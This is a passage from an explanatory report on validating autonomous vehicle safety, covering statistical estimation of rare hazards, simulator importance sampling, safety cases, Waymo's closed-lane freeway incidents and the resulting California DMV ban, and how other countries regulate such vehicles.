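A company's log can also help estimate how often something new will appear. Suppose a fleet records 50 surprises: debris 19 times, animals 12 times, badly marked closures eight times, cyclists riding against traffic five times, and six other kinds once each. The Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen once by the total number of events, which gives an estimated 6/50, or 12%, chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind.

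This works because if any one of the 50 events were removed from the log, its kind would still appear among the other 49, unless it was one of the six whose kind occurred only once. So 6/50 of the events would have been new to the rest of the log, and that share is a reasonable guess for the chance that the next event will be a new kind. If the fleet meets a surprise every 10,000 miles, it should expect a new kind about every 83,000 miles.

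The estimate depends heavily on how engineers sort the events. If they count the 19 pieces of debris as 19 different kinds of object, 25 kinds appear once and the estimate rises to 50%. It falls to zero if they group the six single events as "other obstacles". Li and colleagues' rule of sorting failures by fix would avoid both errors, but engineers often don't know what a fix will cover until they have tried it.

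The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, which may not be true in a new city or season. It gives the chance of something new but not how much harm would result, and it leaves out any failure that nobody noticed.

### Making rare events happen in a simulator

A simulator can produce dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but finding them by simulating random drives is still slow. Engineers would need roughly 10 million simulated drives to estimate a one-in-100,000 probability to within about 10%.

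Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Each simulated drive x gets a weight:

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

P(x) is the drive's probability in ordinary traffic, and Q(x) is its probability in the altered simulator. The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of the drives that crash, divided by the number of drives.

Suppose a car can crash only if a pedestrian steps out and low sun blinds its camera at the same moment. Each happens independently in one drive in 1,000. Engineers make each happen in half of the simulated drives. A drive with both then has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million.

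In 1,000 simulated drives, about 250 have both conditions. If the car crashes in 50 of those 250, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.000004 / 1,000, or one in 5 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 250 million drives to produce 50 crashes.

The method can also make engineers confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose burst water mains would cause a crash in one drive in a million, but the engineers don't suspect this and so don't simulate them more often than they really occur. The 1,000 simulated drives will then almost certainly include no burst main, and the engineers won't see that the true crash probability is six times their estimate.

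#### Searching for dangerous traffic

In real traffic, engineers rarely know in advance which conditions are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to search for them. It simulated a batch of drives, picked out the most dangerous, made the conditions in those drives more likely, and repeated.

The researchers tested two driving systems among five other cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The search made traffic more dangerous by boxing in the test car and making the cars behind it drive about 20% faster. The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. The simulator also ran faster than real time, so the method was 10 to 300 times as fast as road testing for each processor used.

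To check the method, the researchers ran 1.3 million ordinary simulations of one driving system. They estimated the probability of coming within 0.14 seconds of a collision at 12 in a million, with a standard error of 3. The importance-sampling estimate, from 100,000 simulated drives, was 20 in a million with a standard error of 9, so the two agree within their uncertainty. For a less extreme event, coming within 0.19 seconds, the importance-sampling estimate was about 19% lower than the ordinary one, a gap of roughly 2.5 standard errors. The 2-to-20-fold gain excludes the 500,000 simulated drives used in the search.

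The gain is far smaller than in the example with the pedestrian and the sun because a traffic scene has many more variables, roughly 500 in this experiment. The weights multiply across variables, so if altering each variable increased the variance of the estimate by 5%, altering 500 of them would multiply it by about 40 billion. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

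Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided much of this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally except at the few moments when a dangerous manoeuvre could matter. Only those moments affect the weights, so the estimate stays stable over longer drives. The training also used only critical moments, as Liu and Feng propose for addressing the curse of rarity.

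Their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing, and in simulation its crash rates matched those from ordinary simulated traffic. They also drove a real automated car on highway and urban tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car detected. This tests the car's real brakes and steering, but the other drivers' behaviour still comes from a model.

### Surprises that nobody programmed

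A simulator can produce situations its makers did not expect by combining familiar things in new ways, as when O'Kelly and colleagues' program learned to box in the test car. But however many times it runs, it cannot produce anything its model has no way to represent, such as wet concrete if all its roads are solid.

Even when the simulator includes a hazard, its crash estimate will be wrong if it assumes the wrong frequency for that hazard. If drivers make a dangerous swerve twice in a million miles and the simulator has them do it once, its estimate of the resulting crashes will be half the true figure. Running more simulations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on recordings of ordinary traffic, which could not show how people react to driverless cars.

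They argue that a search can still find dangerous scenes when the simulation is wrong about how often those scenes occur. That makes simulation more reliable for finding faults than for proving that a crash rate is low.

Simulators from 2025 and 2026 have similar limits. The agreement between Waymo's simulator and its human raters shows that the simulator can rank paths, but it doesn't show how often a hazard occurs. In NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1, the simulated traffic could not react to the test car.

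Replaying real crashes depends less on the makers' imagination. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, since replacing a reckless driver with a careful one removes the original cause. But police records of human crashes are unlikely to include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

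### Combining test miles with other evidence

The rule of three ignores anything known about a car before the test. Developers usually have evidence from simulations, track tests and analysis of the design. Bayesian inference combines that evidence with the test record, but it normally requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Two engineers could choose different priors and reach very different conclusions.

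Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only how confident they are that the car meets some demanding goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to road testing in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in 10,000. Before testing, its engineers are 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000. After n closures without a wrong entry, their confidence in the one-in-10,000 limit should be at least

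θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−tn)]

Here θ is the prior confidence of 0.9, g is the goal of 0.00001 and t is the limit of 0.0001. The formula assumes that a good car just meets the goal and a bad one just exceeds the limit, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. After 10,000 clean closures, the confidence is at least 96%.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean closures needed for 95% confidence |
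|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
| 80% | about 17,000 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can eliminate most of the testing, but the table also shows how much the required testing depends on that evidence. Engineers who start out 95% confident that the goal is met don't need to test at all.

One wrong entry in the 10,000 closures would greatly reduce the confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method can guarantee. In the worst case, all the engineers' confidence would have rested on the car being nearly perfect, which the failure makes unlikely. The method therefore also needs a limit on how good the car could be. If that limit were one wrong entry in a million closures, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 96% to about 20%.

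The prior confidence also has to come from evidence that would have revealed the fault. A simulator whose cones always stand in neat rows gives little evidence about closures where they don't. Because Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after each of its first three corrections, 90% confidence in the next software fix would need strong support from other evidence.

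## Safety cases and permission to deploy

Test miles, simulation and design analysis each support only part of the claim that a car is safe. A safety case combines them into a single argument that an outsider can check. The rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 define it as a structured argument, backed by relevant evidence, that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

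### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim in a safety case is a falsifiable statement about a particular car, software release and operating domain. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and logs, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. Engineers should also list the doubts that could defeat the claim even if all the evidence is accurate.

Suppose the claim is that a car stops for pedestrians at night, and the evidence is 500 successful track tests with dummies. The argument assumes that the dummies look like real pedestrians to the sensors. If every dummy wore light clothing, the car might still fail to stop for pedestrians in dark clothing. The engineers can repeat the tests with dark clothing or restrict the claim.

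A safety case can be long and well organized but still wrong. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

### Two standards for hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misreads a row of cones. The standard's term for this is "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA's administrator also used in July to describe cars that block ambulances.

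The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example through expert analysis, long test drives and randomised simulation. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, although the standard gives them no way to know how many hazards they have missed, and keep watching for new hazards after release.

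UL 4600, which Koopman drafted and the US standards body UL published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists many topics that developers might forget and requires them to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't set a required mileage or a pass mark.

UL 4600 treats every list of hazards as incomplete. Developers therefore attach measurements to their claims, each with a threshold that, if crossed, shows the claim is false. If a safety case assumes that cars misread fewer than one closure in 1,000, a higher rate on the road invalidates that part of the argument even if nobody is hurt. The standard also requires an independent assessment.

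Developers have published more about the structure of their safety cases than about the evidence supporting them. Aurora released a framework in 2021 whose top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Waymo described its method in a 2023 paper on building a credible case for safety. Neither document gives enough data to check how often the vehicles recognise a closed lane.

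### A safety case for closed freeway lanes

A testable safety claim is that, with a given software release, the car wrongly enters fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed freeway lanes on its routes. The claim that the car never enters closed freeway lanes is too absolute to prove. Never entering them would also sometimes be undesirable, since a police officer may direct the car into one.

The argument could divide this into three smaller claims:

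1. The operator learns of 90% of closures in advance and routes the car around them.
2. At the other closures, the software fails to recognise the closed lane less than once in 2,000 times.
3. When it does recognise the closed lane, the planner enters it anyway less than once in 2,000 times.

The car then meets a tenth of the closures and fails at fewer than one in 1,000 of those, so it fails at fewer than one in 10,000 of all closures, as required. Dividing the claim also reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 separate closures without a wrong entry. The undivided claim would take about 30,000.

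The main doubt is that the closures missing from the operator's list are probably the hardest to recognise. A patrol car parked across a lane after a crash is not on any schedule and may have no cones around it. If the software fails at one in 100 of these closures, the overall failure rate is one in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit. The 3,000 test closures therefore have to resemble the unlisted ones.

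| Source | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | thousands of layouts, including fallen cones, wide gaps and a second hazard beside the closed lane | real crews may use layouts that nobody simulated |
| Test track | real cones, signs and patrol cars at 65 mph, at night, in rain and in low sun | staff can build only a few layouts |
| Road tests with a safety driver | 3,000 separate closures, with a count of wrong entries and of the times the driver prevented one | the driver may take over before the car's choice is clear |
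| Monitoring after release | a check of every car's position against closure lists and police reports | it finds an entry only after it has happened |

The first claim needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the operator's list with highway patrol records. A complete case would add a fourth claim, that the operator keeps other cars away within minutes of one entering a closure. That response could have prevented most of the seven entries on May 18, though not the first.

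### When a remedy fails

Suppose Waymo had made the one-in-10,000 claim for its June software. Eleven entries in the autumn would match that rate only if the cars' routes had included about 110,000 closures, or one every 26 trips. That is implausible for a service that runs mostly on city streets, so the claim would be false for that release.

The failure also weakens the evidence behind the claim. Whatever tests the June software passed did not reveal the fault, so passing the same tests with another release provides little evidence for the claim. Engineers can check a new set of tests by running the June software through it. If the June software passes, the new tests still don't detect the fault.

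An inspector also has to decide how far to trust the company's process for judging its own fixes. Suppose the inspector was 90% confident that the first fix would work because nine of the company's last ten fixes had worked. After three more failures, the record is 9 out of 13, or 69%. If the 90% was only a first impression, worth about as much as one observation, the same three failures would reduce it to less than 25%.

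This may undervalue fixes that lowered the rate of wrong entries without ending them, so a safety case should include the number of closures the cars passed correctly. It should also establish which of the two errors described in Waymo's July report to NHTSA occurred, or show separately that the remedy corrects each.

### Claims that rest on reasoning

A company might argue that its car will handle layouts it has never encountered because it reasons about why crews put out cones. This argument is attractive because tests of a few hundred layouts could then count as evidence about thousands of others. To justify this inference, the company has to show three things that an ordinary road test does not establish.

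The model has to be correct. Engineers can test this by changing one cause at a time on a track, for example by moving the cones to the shoulder while leaving the workers in the lane. People outside the team should also look for missing causes, such as shared software that can lead several robotaxis into the same closed lane.

The model's inputs have to be correct in the conditions where it matters. For ice, engineers would need to compare the car's estimates of grip with measured friction on many cold roads. For floods, they would compare its estimates of water depth with gauge readings.

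Finally, the model's conclusions have to control the car's path. To test this, engineers can change a conclusion from "left lane closed" to "right lane closed", keep the camera images the same, and see whether the path changes. A separate checker should pass this test easily because engineers designed it to be able to veto any path, but the tests on Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that a driving model's written reasons might fail it.

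If each of the three conditions held in 99% of rare scenes, independently of the others, all three would hold in about 97%. The reasoning could then be unreliable in about three rare scenes out of 100, far more than one in 10,000.

### California's rules and the freeway ban

California replaced its rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must test it for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to offer a commercial service. The maker must also prepare a safety case.

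Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company with a permit must drive 25,000 test miles and update its safety case to add a new type of road. If a test car met one closed lane every 1,000 miles, it would meet 25 over that distance. Handling all 25 correctly would show only that the car fails at fewer than about 12% of closed lanes in general.

The rules require tests under controlled conditions that simulate the operating domain as closely as practicable, but the standard for approval doesn't mention any rare situations. Under the definition of a safety case, the description "may include" how testing covers unknown unsafe scenarios, so the maker largely chooses which scenarios to test.

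The California DMV checks the safety case, sometimes with outside experts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used. They describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it, because it can be technical and bulky. Officials can request more, but they may approve a car without examining the data behind its safety case.

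Officials also have wide discretion. They must approve a complete application once testing satisfies them that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define that term.

The requirements for emergencies are more specific. Since July, companies have had to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. A safety case must also describe how the company tests its incident response plans, for example in dry runs. This partly meets San Francisco's request, made after the power cut, for exercises, but the rules do not require a drill with a whole fleet.

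#### How the department can restrict a permit

The California DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and the areas, hours, road types or weather in which it operates. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The department therefore did not have to wait for a crash before banning Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

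*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. It apparently still allows tests with a person behind the wheel. A company has five days after such an order to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

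The department's rules allow it to suspend any car whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's recall over closed lanes covers its whole driverless fleet, so the department could have stopped the company's service on city streets as well.

#### The terms for lifting the ban

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo must submit data describing how it has corrected the problems with construction zones and emergency vehicles. The California DMV will review the data and must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

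The department has not announced how many closures the cars must pass or any test they must take. This lets officials adapt their demands to whatever Waymo finds, but outsiders will struggle to judge whether the eventual decision is sound. Officials could make the condition stricter with little effort by asking Waymo to show that the June software fails the company's new tests.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviews how robotaxi companies protect their passengers. In August 2026, it wrote to Waymo about an updated passenger safety plan for new service areas and a new vehicle (CPUC, 2026). The DMV's rules do not change the CPUC's requirements, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

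### Recalls and pending US law

The federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and lights. None of those standards tests how an automated driving system handles a closed lane or a flood.

NHTSA's main power applies after deployment. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the first freeway recall on June 8, and the report was dated June 12, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026). Waymo began installing the new software four days later. NHTSA does not have to test a remedy before a company installs it, so the first independent review may come only if the problem returns. Recall queries, such as the one into Waymo and school buses, provide that review.

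The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case before deployment. Another proposal would set federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Neither would by itself specify how many road closures or floods a car must handle correctly.

### Rules outside the United States

A United Nations working party completed a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026, and countries were due to vote on it in June. The draft combines an audit of the maker's safety management with a safety case, track tests, road tests and reports from cars in service. Countries that approve vehicles before sale would have an authority check all this, while countries such as the United States could keep letting makers certify their own vehicles.

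An older UN regulation, No. 157, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver ready to take over. Its track tests include several obstacles in a row and a target that represents a blocked lane. These tests show whether a car stops for something in its path, but not whether it stays out of a closed lane that is empty.

A European Union regulation has covered the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Makers must cover a minimum set of traffic scenarios and add others relevant to the vehicle's operating domain. An independent technical service tests the vehicle, and a national authority grants approval. Each country still decides where the vehicles may operate.

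Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The Act leaves the choice of tests to later rules, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information.

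In China, companies usually move in stages from tests with a safety driver to driverless service, with permits from city authorities. Test institutes first examine the cars on closed tracks, and a 2022 national standard for these tests includes a lane obstructed by traffic cones. In 2025, an Apollo Go car fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, which suggests that passing tests on a few standard layouts is not enough.

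| Authority | Tests of rare situations before deployment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California | required in general terms; the maker mostly chooses them | the DMV, from the maker's description |
| US federal government | none required | NHTSA, after a defect appears |
| UN draft regulation | required, to suit the operating domain | an approval authority, or the maker where it certifies itself |
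| European Union | a minimum set of scenarios, plus relevant others | a technical service and a national authority |
| United Kingdom | left to later rules | the government |
| China | some standard track tests | test institutes and city authorities |

None of these regulatory systems requires enough encounters with any one rare hazard to measure a low failure rate, but Europe and China at least have someone other than the maker test the car before it goes into service.

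### Proof first or learning on the road

People who want faster deployment argue that waiting costs lives. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers to waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, partly because the cars improved with use. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, makes a similar case. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that she described the technology as "not perfection" but safer than human drivers, and believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

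The harm a restriction does depends on how much robotaxi driving it prevents. Suppose California's ban shifts a million miles of driving a week from robotaxis to human drivers. At the average US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, those miles would lead to about 0.6 deaths a year, so even perfect robotaxis would save less than one life a year. A fleet 200 times larger could save more than 100. The main argument against delay is therefore that it could slow the growth of a much larger future fleet, but a temporary ban on one type of road may not slow it much.

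The opposing argument is about who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a road worker in a construction zone has no say in whether one drives past. Even if robotaxis lower the average crash rate, the worker can still object if the benefits go to other people. State Senator Dave Cortese told Baron that Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding quickly with little local control. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, wants self-driving cars to meet a higher standard before widespread use.

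Waymo also only partly meets Mawakana's condition of openness. It publishes crash comparisons, but not how its cars perform at closed lanes or how often its remote staff make mistakes.

Specialists who think the cars are safe on average can still support a restriction. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says that autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often cannot understand context. Koopman calls the ban firmer action than regulators have taken before and "a good thing".

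The choice between strict proof and public experiment is less stark when a company can name the hazard in advance. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that construction and police activity could be different on freeways. Construction and police activity both contributed to the ban a year later.

A company can also look for such hazards with a trained driver at the wheel. If 50 test cars each visited four different closures a night, with their advance list of closures switched off, they would pass 3,000 in 15 nights and 30,000 in 150. Encountering 30,000 on passenger trips could take years. The workers would still face some risk, but the driver could brake. Nobody can schedule visits to emergency closures, flash floods or earthquakes, so a regulator has to decide how much untested risk to allow for those.
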